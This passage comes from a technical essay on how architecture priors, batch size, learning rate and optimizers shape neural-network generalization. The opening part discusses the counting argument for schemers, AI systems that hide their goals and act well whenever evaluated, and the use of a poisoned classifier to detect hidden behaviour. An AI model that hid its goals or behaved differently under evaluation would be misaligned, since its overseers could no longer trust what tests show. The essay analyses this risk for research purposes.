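They also doubt that a trained system would store a goal separately from its other abilities. They see a goal as a description of a pattern of behaviour, so they think we should predict the behaviour first. Defenders of the counting argument point out that people do seem to have goals that persist across situations, and sometimes hide them from those who evaluate them. If networks develop something similar, we still need to ask which goal they acquire.

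### Limits of the evidence from classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers usually draw the training and test images from the same source. A classifier that fits the training set by memorizing it makes visible mistakes on the test set. A schemer would pass ordinary tests because it behaves well whenever it expects evaluation. Low test error therefore rules out the memorization in the overfitting argument, but not the scheming that Carlsmith describes.

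Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance remains predictable even on test sets that look fairly different. That is some evidence that behaviour carries over to new situations. A commenter on their essay raised a more relevant case, a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues. In that study, a system trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Training can produce the wrong goal when two goals fit the data equally well, and a little extra data can sometimes separate them. But this system was not hiding its goal. More varied data may not work as well against a schemer, which would give the right answers on those examples too.

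The relevant prior may also differ from the one Mingard and colleagues studied. They started training from random weights, whereas Carlsmith's concern includes language models that are trained further on goal-directed tasks. That further training starts from a network that already has complex abilities, so the volume a goal occupies among random networks may be a poor guide to the probability that the training produces it. One participant in the debate suggested the NNGP as a more realistic prior than random programs. But the NNGP does not learn features, and a network would presumably need to learn them to represent a goal or recognize a test.

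Local volume estimates are too imprecise to show whether schemers or other systems occupy more parameter volume. For Pythia, an error of 0.001% in the exponent changes the probability by 3,600 orders of magnitude. A far smaller difference between schemers and other systems could still determine which one training produces.

Scherlis and Belrose nevertheless hope that the method can help detect hidden behaviour. Their poisoned network had a smaller local volume even when they measured it on clean training images, where it behaved indistinguishably from the normal network. A hidden goal might also reduce local volume if it requires extra information. So far they have tested the method only on a classifier trained to make mistakes, with a normal network for comparison. An investigator who suspected a language model of scheming might have no honest copy to compare it with.

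## How learning rate, batch size and optimizer change generalization

Nobody can compare SGD with random sampling on a large practical network, but researchers can train the same network in several ways and compare the results. If the architecture, data and distribution of initial weights stay the same, so does the prior P(f), and any consistent difference in test error must come from the training procedure. That difference is good evidence of an implicit bias only when the networks fit the training data about equally well. Otherwise, one run may simply have stopped too early or used a poor learning rate.

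### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They set no limit on training time and stopped when the loss no longer improved. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss L_max and compared it with the loss L at the solution:

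sharpness = 100 × (L_max − L) / (1 + L)

The table gives averages over five runs, with the small-batch figure first in each pair.

| Network and data | Training accuracy, small / large batch | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66% / 99.92% | 98.03% / 97.81% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 99.99% / 98.35% | 64.02% / 59.45% | 1.4 / 311 |
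| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.89% / 99.66% | 80.04% / 77.26% | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.99% / 99.99% | 89.24% / 87.26% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.56% / 99.88% | 49.58% / 46.45% | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.10% / 99.57% | 63.08% / 57.81% | 13 / 422 |

Large batches lowered test accuracy in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. In four of the six, the large-batch network's training accuracy was at least as high as the small-batch network's, so poor fit to the training data can't be the main reason. The cause is less clear for the speech network, whose large-batch runs also fitted the training data less well.

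The large-batch solutions were also far sharper. When the loss is near zero, a sharpness of 925 means that changing each parameter by about 0.001 can raise the loss by about 9. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small batches pushes the parameters out of narrow valleys, and that large batches have too little noise to do this. On the shallow CIFAR-10 network, test accuracy fell steeply once the batch size passed about 500.

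### Why SGD leaves sharp minima

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum can be if gradient descent is to settle there. Take a single parameter θ with loss aθ²/2, where a is the curvature. One step gives

θ_new = (1 − ηa)θ

If ηa is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at a minimum with a curvature below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum with a curvature of 19 but not at one with a curvature of 21.

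Small batches make the condition stricter because each batch has its own curvature. Suppose half the batches have a curvature of 20 and half have none, all with the same minimum. The average curvature is 10, so full-batch training with a learning rate of 0.15 multiplies θ by −0.5 at each step and converges. With small batches, half the steps leave θ unchanged and the other half multiply it by −2, so θ moves away from the minimum.

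The loss of a real network is not a perfect parabola, so a large step doesn't necessarily make the parameters diverge. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) proved this for a model with one parameter in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. For a simple example, suppose the model outputs θ², the correct answer is 1 and the loss is (1 − θ²)²/4. The curvature at θ = 1 is 2, so the learning rate must be below 1 for θ to settle there. At a learning rate of 1.2, θ ends up jumping between about 0.73 and 1.14, and the training loss alternates between 0.054 and 0.022 instead of continuing to fall.

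Leaving a sharp minimum may not change the network's predictions, since flat and sharp minima can compute the same function. Andriushchenko and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Kaur and colleagues in which full-batch training with large steps found flat solutions that generalized badly. The stability condition helps explain why SGD finds flat solutions, but we need another reason to expect those solutions to generalize.

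### Closing the gap between large and small batches

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Keskar and colleagues, one pass through the data had about 195 updates with small batches but only ten with large ones. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that the number of updates mattered more than the batch size itself. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 or 256 and made three changes to large-batch training:

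1. They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the batch sizes.
2. They calculated the statistics for batch normalization on groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch.
3. They lengthened training until the number of updates matched that of small-batch training, which took up to 32 times as many passes through the data.

The table gives validation accuracy as they added each change to the previous ones.

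| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Smaller normalization groups | Equal number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
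| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

With all three changes, large batches did slightly better than small ones in five cases and about equally well in the sixth. Hoffer and colleagues set the learning rate by a rule instead of tuning it for each network. They compared the networks' final accuracy without matching them on training loss.

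They also found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, so the weights need a great many updates to move far. Training for longer at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after the validation error had stopped falling. Keskar and colleagues, who trained until the loss stopped improving, may therefore have ended their large-batch runs too early.

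Batch noise may still matter despite these results. The improved large-batch training raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which kept the variance of the noise in each update about the same as in small-batch training.

*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) instead kept the number of passes through the data equal, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 90 epochs at every batch size. It raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, on the reasoning that 32 small steps in nearly the same direction are roughly equivalent to one step 32 times as long. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 8,192 cut the number of updates from about 450,000 to 14,000, but validation error rose only from 23.60% to 23.74%. The training curves also matched after the first 20 or so epochs. Large batches therefore don't always need as many updates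 as small ones to reach a similar validation error. However, Hoffer and colleagues report that raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size worked less well on CIFAR-10.

The learning rate had to rise gradually over the first five epochs. Without this warmup, large batches gave a validation error about 1.2 points higher than small batches did, and a training error about 2.1 points higher. Beyond a batch size of 8,192, training and validation error both rose. Poor optimization could account for these increases, so they are not evidence that large batches lead to worse solutions among those that fit the data.

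### Training without batch noise

A batch of 8,192 images is still less than 1% of ImageNet. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with full-batch updates, each computed on the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

| Training method | Passes through the data | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
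| Full batch, otherwise similar settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty calculated on groups of 32 images | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |
| SGD with the gradient penalty | 300 | 117,000 | 95.81% |

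Most of the initial gap came from poor optimization. Full-batch training made far fewer updates, and its loss had sudden jumps. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length, reduced the instability and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. SGD still made about 30% fewer errors, with an error rate of 4.30% compared with 6.15% for full-batch training.

The gradient penalty removed this remaining difference. Its form comes from an analysis of what gradient descent does when its steps are not infinitely small. To a good approximation, gradient descent with learning rate η follows the smooth downhill path of a modified loss:

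L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

For example, take the loss θ²/2 and a learning rate of 0.2. One step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.8. Following the smooth path of the original loss for the same time multiplies θ by e^(−0.2), or 0.819. Following the path of the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−0.22), or 0.803, so the extra term accounts for most of the difference between gradient descent and the original smooth path.

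For SGD, the penalty is the average squared length of the gradients of individual batches. This equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients. SGD is therefore slightly biased toward solutions where different batches have similar gradients. A network that has learned a rule common to all the batches can have a lower penalty than one that trades off errors on some batches against errors on others.

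Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to the full-batch loss. Each group of images stayed the same throughout training, so the penalty introduced no batch noise. Adding the same penalty to SGD had no significant effect, which suggests that SGD already gets most of the penalty's benefit. Adding random noise to the gradients of the original 300-update run did not bring its accuracy up to SGD's. One kind of noise raised accuracy from 75.42% to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%.

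These runs still used random flips and crops of the images. Without augmentation, the full-batch method reached 89.17%. SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% with a doubled learning rate, so comparing only the default settings would have made full-batch training look better. On a fixed dataset with ten altered versions of each image, the two methods reached 95.11% and 95.20%. With the penalty and clipping, full-batch training also matched or slightly exceeded SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and came within about half a point on VGG-16.

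Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization on CIFAR-10. This agrees with Pakman and colleagues' finding that full batches usually did better in their binary networks. But the optimizer may still have a useful bias, because Geiping and colleagues recovered the last two points of ResNet-18's accuracy only by adding SGD's bias to the loss. They also used ten times as many passes through the data and tuned the settings for full-batch training.

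### Large steps and sparse features

Andriushchenko and colleagues propose another way large learning rates can help. They show that SGD with one example per step is equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with random noise added to the labels. This noise grows with the training loss, so it disappears as the network fits the data. Large steps that bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss keep the loss high, which maintains the noise.

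The effect of this noise is easiest to follow in a diagonal linear network, whose output is

u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + … + u_d v_d x_d

The gradient for u_i is proportional to v_i, and vice versa, so the noise in each weight scales with the size of its partner. Random changes that scale with a quantity's size tend to shrink it. For example, if we repeatedly multiply a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average over many trials stays the same, but 25 multiplications by each reduce the number to less than 0.1% of its original value. In the network, the noise shrinks all the pairs, while the gradient restores the ones needed to fit the data. After the learning rate drops, the network fits the data using few inputs.

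Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with 80 examples and 200 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. Training longer with large steps gave sparser solutions and lower test loss. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps generally did not find the sparsest solution, so this mechanism needs both large steps and noise. Geiping and colleagues' result is compatible with this finding because their explicit penalty may do some of what noise does here.

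The experiment that best controls for training fit used three-layer networks. A small random network with two units in each hidden layer labeled 50 examples, and SGD trained a larger network, with ten units per hidden layer, on them. Every run reached the same training loss of 0.001, but runs that took large steps for longer had lower test loss. The learning rate therefore influenced which of the networks that fit the data SGD found.

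The effects were also large in deep networks. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum or augmentation had a test error between 12% and 35%, depending on the learning rate and its schedule. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 had an error of 60% with a small learning rate and 35% with a large one. These comparisons are between poor and good settings rather than between two well-tuned ones. The same pattern appeared with momentum and standard augmentation.

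To measure sparsity, Andriushchenko and colleagues counted the active units for each image, treating units with nearly identical activity as one. In a late layer of the DenseNet, the share of active units was typically 50% to 60% with small steps and 10% to 20% with large ones. In ResNets trained with small steps, the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights, so they learned few new features. The share of active units and the test error fell together, but Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether one causes the other on natural images.

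Too much noise can keep a network from fitting its training data. In one experiment that fitted a curve to 12 points, very large steps prevented the network from matching all of them. The architecture could express a perfect fit, but the training procedure limited which functions the network could reach.

### The order in which patterns are learned

A network trained with a small learning rate is often more accurate early in training. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The network that started at 0.01 had higher training and validation accuracy until epoch 60, when the learning rate dropped. The network that started at 0.1 then overtook it.

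Their explanation is that the learning rate changes which patterns a network learns first. They constructed a dataset with two kinds of pattern:

- The "cloud" pattern places the two classes in noisy clouds on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A linear rule separates them, but the learner needs many examples to locate the boundary accurately.
- The "three-point" pattern consists of three nearby points in a row, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in the other. No linear rule separates them, but a network can memorize them from a few examples.

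Of 10,000 training examples, 2,000 contain only the cloud pattern, 2,000 contain only the three-point pattern, and 6,000 contain both. With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the three points. It then classifies the 6,000 mixed examples correctly, so they have little loss and contribute little to learning the clouds. The remaining 2,000 cloud-only examples are too few for the network to locate the boundary between the clouds.

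With a large learning rate, noise prevents the units from switching on and off at the precise places needed to separate the three points. The network first learns the cloud boundary from all 8,000 examples that contain it. When the learning rate drops, it learns the three points from the 2,000 examples where nothing else predicts the label.

Li and colleagues proved that a network trained with a small learning rate can have higher test error than one that starts with a larger rate. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with artificial Gaussian noise and a penalty on large weights. The network trained with the small rate reaches a training loss at least as low as the other network's, so poorer fit can't explain its higher test error.

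In one experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers added a small patch that was easy to memorize and predicted the label. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 64% had both the picture and the patch, and 16% had only the patch. A network trained with a small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately. Its accuracy on normal images was 70%, compared with about 83% when the same network trained on the full dataset without patches. With a large learning rate, the network did not memorize the patch until the rate dropped.

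Adding noise inside the network had a similar effect. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, it raised the validation accuracy of a network with a small learning rate by 4.72 points. The patch experiment shows that the learning rate can reverse the order of learning, but it uses an artificial shortcut. Li and colleagues also tracked accuracy by epoch instead of comparing networks at equal training loss.

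### Adam and SGD

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a two-class problem where SGD makes no test errors, while Adam and other adaptive optimizers can have a test error arbitrarily close to 50%.

A problem of this kind can use 60 training examples with the label +1 and 40 with the label −1. The first input equals the label, and the second and third inputs are always 1. Each positive example also has one private input, and each negative example has five. A private input is 1 for its own example and 0 for all others.

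With squared loss and weights that start at zero, the first gradient step changes the first three weights in proportion to 100, 20 and 20. A new negative example gets a score proportional to −100 + 20 + 20 = −60, so it is classified correctly, and further training does not reverse this. Adam's first step essentially doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so it changes all three weights by the same amount. The same example then gets a score proportional to −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 and is misclassified.

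Adam still fits all 100 training examples, because their private inputs correct the predictions that would otherwise be wrong. Those inputs don't help with new examples, so Adam misclassifies every new negative one. Two optimizers can therefore fit the same data perfectly with the same linear model and still generalize very differently.

Wilson and colleagues also found that adaptive methods generalized worse than SGD on several practical deep networks, often significantly, even when they fitted the training data better. Later work supports the claim that the optimizers find different solutions, but not that SGD's are always better. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data in Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent found a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam found a curved one that was closer to the best possible classifier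 and had higher test accuracy. Adam also generalized better on datasets with spurious correlations, where a stronger preference for simple solutions is a disadvantage because a simple feature predicts the label in training but not when conditions change.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible theoretical reason for the difference. It extends results for linear models to networks where multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Each optimizer tends to maximize the margin, meaning how clearly the network separates the training examples relative to the size of its weights. Gradient descent measures that size by the ordinary length of the weight vector, while Adam uses the largest single weight. By ordinary length, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) are twice as large as (1, 0, 0, 0),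 but by Adam's measure they are the same size. This should make Adam less likely to concentrate on a few weights. The theorem requires a decreasing learning rate and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

### Muon and comparisons at equal loss

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they find as well as for their speed. Muon, a newer optimizer that has attracted attention for training large language models, is a useful test. It treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes all of that matrix's singular values approximately equal. If a gradient has one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 0.1, SGD moves 100 times as far in the first direction, while Muon moves about equally far in both.

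*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that SGD learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, whereas Muon learns them at the same rate. In a toy task that combined several types of data, a simplified version of Muon tended not to learn representations that generalized. Muon therefore lacks one form of simplicity bias that SGD has, even with the same architecture and prior. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) argues that noise from small batches restores this bias, which would make the optimizer's effect depend on batch size.

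Implementation details may also matter. In theory, Muon maximizes a margin based on each weight matrix's largest singular value, but practical versions use a fixed number of approximation steps, which only roughly equalize the singular values of each update. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when this approximation changes the bias, and proves that the theoretical bias returns if the number of approximation steps grows logarithmically during training.

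For language models, *Nexus* (2026) separates an optimizer's speed from its bias by comparing models at the same pretraining loss. It plotted average loss on later tasks against loss on held-out pretraining text for checkpoints trained with AdamW and Muon. Muon had no advantage on the later tasks beyond what its pretraining loss explained. Because the models are matched on held-out text, the comparison tests whether the optimizers differ in how well that performance carries over to other tasks, but not whether they differ in how well they generalize to new text of the same kind.

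Nexus, a modified version of AdamW that the paper introduces, achieved lower loss on later tasks at the same pretraining loss. Normalizing the length of the gradients before passing them to Adam did not reproduce the improvement. Changing the optimizer can therefore affect what a language model learns even at equal pretraining loss, although replacing AdamW with Muon did not have this effect in these experiments.

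## Whether optimizer effects are second-order corrections

The optimizer and its settings can change test error even when the architecture, and therefore the prior, stays the same. Mingard and colleagues accept this but call such changes second-order. In mathematics, a second-order term shrinks with the square of some small quantity, so the first-order term outweighs it once that quantity is small enough. Nobody has identified such a quantity for neural networks, so here "second-order" just means "smaller than the effect of the prior". Whether that is true depends on how one measures the two effects.

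Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks with so many parameters generalize at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes. The first calls for comparing the network with blind guessing, and the second for measuring how many of its remaining errors disappear.

### Accuracy above chance and remaining errors

The table shows both comparisons for Peleg and Hein's experiments on two digits and Pakman and colleagues' experiments on ten classes. The results from Pakman and colleagues are for the base network with full-batch training. The share due to sampling is the sampled networks' accuracy above chance divided by the trained networks' accuracy above chance.

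| Task | Training examples | Share due to sampling | Error, sampled | Error, trained | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 against 7 | 16 | 71% | 17.2% | 3.7% | 4.6 |
| MNIST, ten classes | 30 | 38% | 71.5% | 41.3% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, ten classes | 300 | 77% | 33.4% | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| MNIST, ten classes | 600 | 83% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 30 | 44% | 68.3% | 41.2% | 1.7 |
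| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 300 | 78% | 37.9% | 23.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 600 | 86% | 32.7% | 23.6% | 1.4 |

With two digits, random sampling accounts for most of the accuracy above chance, yet SGD cuts the error more than fourfold. With ten MNIST classes, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions as the training set grows. The share of above-chance accuracy due to sampling more than doubles, which suggests that the optimizer matters less, but the ratio of sampling error to SGD error also rises, which suggests that it matters more. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls, so both measures suggest that the optimizer matters less. The wider and deeper networks show the same difference between the two datasets. The rise on MNIST depends on the training method, since the base network's ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4 with small batches.

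The share of above-chance accuracy due to sampling approaches 100% whenever both methods learn the task well. If sampled networks are 98% accurate on a ten-class task and trained ones are 99.9% accurate, sampling accounts for 98% of the accuracy above chance, even though the sampled networks make 20 times as many errors. The ratio of errors has the opposite weakness, because it is the same for a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% as for a drop from 40% to 20%. It also leaves out how the sampled networks came to be so far above chance.

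On the logarithmic scale that Mingard and colleagues mostly use, SGD and the posterior typically differ by less than one order of magnitude out of about 30. A difference that small can still correspond to a large change in test error. When they raised Adam's batch size from 32 to 512, the average error more than doubled, from 1.13% to 2.67%. If errors on different images are independent and each is rare, the chance of labeling all 100 test images correctly falls from about 32% to 7%, which is two thirds of an order of magnitude, or about 2% of the scale.

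The optimizer's effect is not always tiny on this scale either. If errors on the two-digit task are independent and equally likely on every image, the chance of labeling 100 images correctly is about 10^−30 for guessing, 10^−8.2 for sampled networks and 10^−1.6 for SGD. The prior accounts for about 22 orders of magnitude and the optimizer for about 6.6 more.

### The case for calling the effects small

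In the MNIST comparisons of Mingard et al., four optimizers at several settings all gave errors below 3%, where guessing would give 50%. Raising the learning rate also largely offset the effect of a larger batch. Hoffer et al. and Geiping et al. closed much larger gaps by adjusting other settings.

Mingard and colleagues add that plain gradient descent, when it converges, generalizes nearly as well as SGD and its variants. If the optimizer were the reason networks generalize at all, the cause would have to lie in gradient descent itself, not in batch noise or Adam's scaling of its steps.

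Removing the architecture's bias reduces generalization far more than changing the optimizer does. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for any frequency, and gradient descent could fit it to data but could not make it generalize. Gradient descent therefore does not supply enough simplicity bias to make up for an architecture that lacks it. Random sampling gets well above chance without an optimizer.

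The optimizers all move step by step from a random start, so their agreement shows only that the choice among them matters little on these tasks. It does not show how any of them compares with random sampling. The tasks were also easy, and Mingard and colleagues say that the optimizer may have a larger effect on problems where networks make more errors.

### Leading SGD to a bad solution

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made SGD fit its training data and still generalize badly. Their method has three steps:

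1. Make several copies of every training image, set a random selection of pixels in each copy to zero, and give each copy a random label.
2. Train a network on these copies from random weights until it has memorized the labels.
3. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels.

The first two steps never use the correct labels, so the starting network contains no information about which answers to avoid. Liu and colleagues tried this with four architectures on four image datasets. They also tested common additions to plain SGD. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of 100% in every case.

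| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from memorized random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the bad start nearly tripled the error, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. The architecture, training data, optimizer, prior and posterior were the same for both starts. From the bad start, SGD changed the network just enough to fit the correct labels, moving the weights by about 0.2 times the size of the final weights, compared with about 0.95 times from a random start.

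The experiment with adversarial starts rules out the claim that good solutions are so plentiful that SGD finds one from any starting point. It does not refute the weaker architectural claim, which concerns random starts. P_SGD(f|S) is defined using random initial weights, and a random draw would practically never produce a network that has memorized tens of thousands of random labels. The argument from basins of attraction also allows bad solutions to attract SGD from a small part of parameter space.

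The experiment counts at least as much against the view that SGD supplies the simplicity, which is the view Liu and colleagues were criticizing. If plain SGD strongly favoured simple functions, it should have moved away from a complicated network. When SGD starts from random weights, the initial function is already simple, so the trained network's simplicity may come largely from the starting point, and therefore from the architecture.

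Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, matters far more than researchers had thought. Their results also support another explanation, that larger steps may be enough to escape. Momentum is not a penalty, yet it nearly closed the gap on its own, and its usual setting of 0.9 makes the steps about ten times as large in the long run. Liu and colleagues used standard learning rate schedules and accept that an unusually high learning rate might let plain SGD escape too.

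Adding noise can also help SGD escape a bad starting point. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) starts from a similar network, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, because both the gradient and the batch noise vanish. With random noise added to the labels at each step, SGD escaped and came within 1% of the accuracy it reaches from a random start. Starting from random labels is not always harmful, however. *Learning from setbacks* cites work that found benefits, and examines when the harm occurs.

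### Random starts of different sizes

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) found a drop of almost the same size without an adversarial start. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from random weights and varied only the scale of those weights, using 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5 with ten runs each. With a batch size of 128 and a low learning rate of 0.001, SGD's average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy was above 99.5% throughout. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, test accuracy varied by only four to five points.

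The network used batch normalization, which cancels the scale of a layer's weights. Random networks should therefore compute much the same functions at every scale, so the prior should hardly change. Peleg and Hein had already shown in small networks that the scale of the initial weights can change SGD's accuracy without changing the accuracy of random sampling. The new result extends this to a more practical network and all of CIFAR-10, but doesn't include a comparison with random sampling.

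The scale may matter because it changes the size of each optimizer step relative to the weights. Suppose multiplying a layer's weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient then becomes c times smaller while the weights are c times larger, so each SGD step is c² times smaller relative to the weights. From the smallest scale to the largest, c is 25, so SGD's relative steps start out 625 times smaller. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so its relative steps start out only 25 times smaller.

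Longer training did not help. After 5,000 epochs instead of 300, the differences between scales were essentially the same. Das and colleagues propose that SGD's noise erases the influence of the start at a rate set by

(1/B) × Σ η²

where B is the batch size and the sum runs over all training steps. Extending training to 5,000 epochs makes this quantity 17 times as large, while raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 makes it 10,000 times as large. The higher learning rate cut the range of test accuracies to 8.1 points. A standard recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed it completely and reached 94.2%.

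Das and colleagues chose the low learning rate to expose the effect, not through tuning. Their experiment still shows that the posterior alone cannot determine the result of SGD, even from random starts. The success of the standard recipe does not show that SGD samples from the posterior, because a procedure whose result does not depend on the scale of its initial weights can still be biased toward some solutions.

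### Language models with the same loss

Image classifiers that fit the same data can differ on test images, and language models can differ in usefulness even when their predictions are practically the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text from known rules, they could calculate the true probability of every missing word and the lowest loss any model can reach. For text from a randomly generated grammar, that minimum was 3.196.

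They then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The table compares two models with the same 235-million-parameter architecture and a hypothetical model whose representations are the true probabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
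| Trained with an extra objective that impairs later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The small differences in loss cannot explain the differences in accuracy, since the table of true probabilities has the lowest loss and the worst accuracy. But the extra objective was designed to reduce accuracy, so the comparison, like the random-label experiment, proves that bad solutions exist but not that ordinary optimizers differ this much.

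Ordinary training gave smaller differences. When Liu, Xie and colleagues continued training after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy on later tasks rose by 1.6% on the grammar text and 4.0% on another artificial dataset. Larger models also did 2.0% to 6.9% better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

P(f) does not capture these differences, because two networks that compute the same function count as one, however differently they compute it. That is reasonable when the only question is how a classifier labels new images. But when people adapt a model to other tasks, they build on its internal features, which P(f) does not measure. An optimizer could therefore have an important effect on adaptation without changing the probability of any function.

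Liu, Xie and colleagues also explain why SGD can keep changing a language model after its loss has reached the minimum. The surrounding text usually doesn't determine a missing word, so even a perfect model has some loss on each example, and the batch noise never disappears. They proved that under certain conditions this noise moves SGD toward flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss. The theorem assumes a tiny learning rate η and on the order of 1/η² steps, or about a million if η is 0.001.

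The experiments measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the parameters. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the impaired one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The theorem concerns SGD, but the experiments used AdamW, so the link between them is only suggestive.

### Models that do not fit their data exactly

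The claim that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler is about networks that make no training errors. Large language models don't meet this condition, because developers train them in roughly one pass over an enormous amount of text, and the same words can continue in many ways. Even a perfect model of the artificial grammar would give the correct word a geometric mean probability of only about 4%. Guess and check would never find a network that predicted every word correctly, so P_B(f|S) has no useful meaning here.

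If a model sees each passage only once, its loss on that passage before the update already measures its performance on new text. This also largely removes the original puzzle, because there is little gap between training and test performance to explain. The open questions are how the loss falls so far with the available data, and what else the model learns in the process.

One could replace the condition of zero errors with a posterior that weights each parameter setting by the probability it gives to the training text. Langevin dynamics samples this posterior, but nobody can sample it for a large language model. In an online discussion, Mingard said that whether SGD and random sampling still agree for large architectures and datasets is an important question, and that testing this takes far more computation.

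A more practical approach is to train several architectures with several optimizers, stop every run at the same loss on held-out text, and compare performance on later tasks. If results varied more between architectures than between optimizers, the optimizer's effect would be secondary in that sense, at least for those tasks. Existing studies cover only parts of this comparison. *Nexus* found no difference between AdamW and Muon at equal loss, but did find one for a modified AdamW. For architecture, Liu, Xie and colleagues cite a study in which a deep, narrow transformer did better than a wide, shallow one with the same loss.

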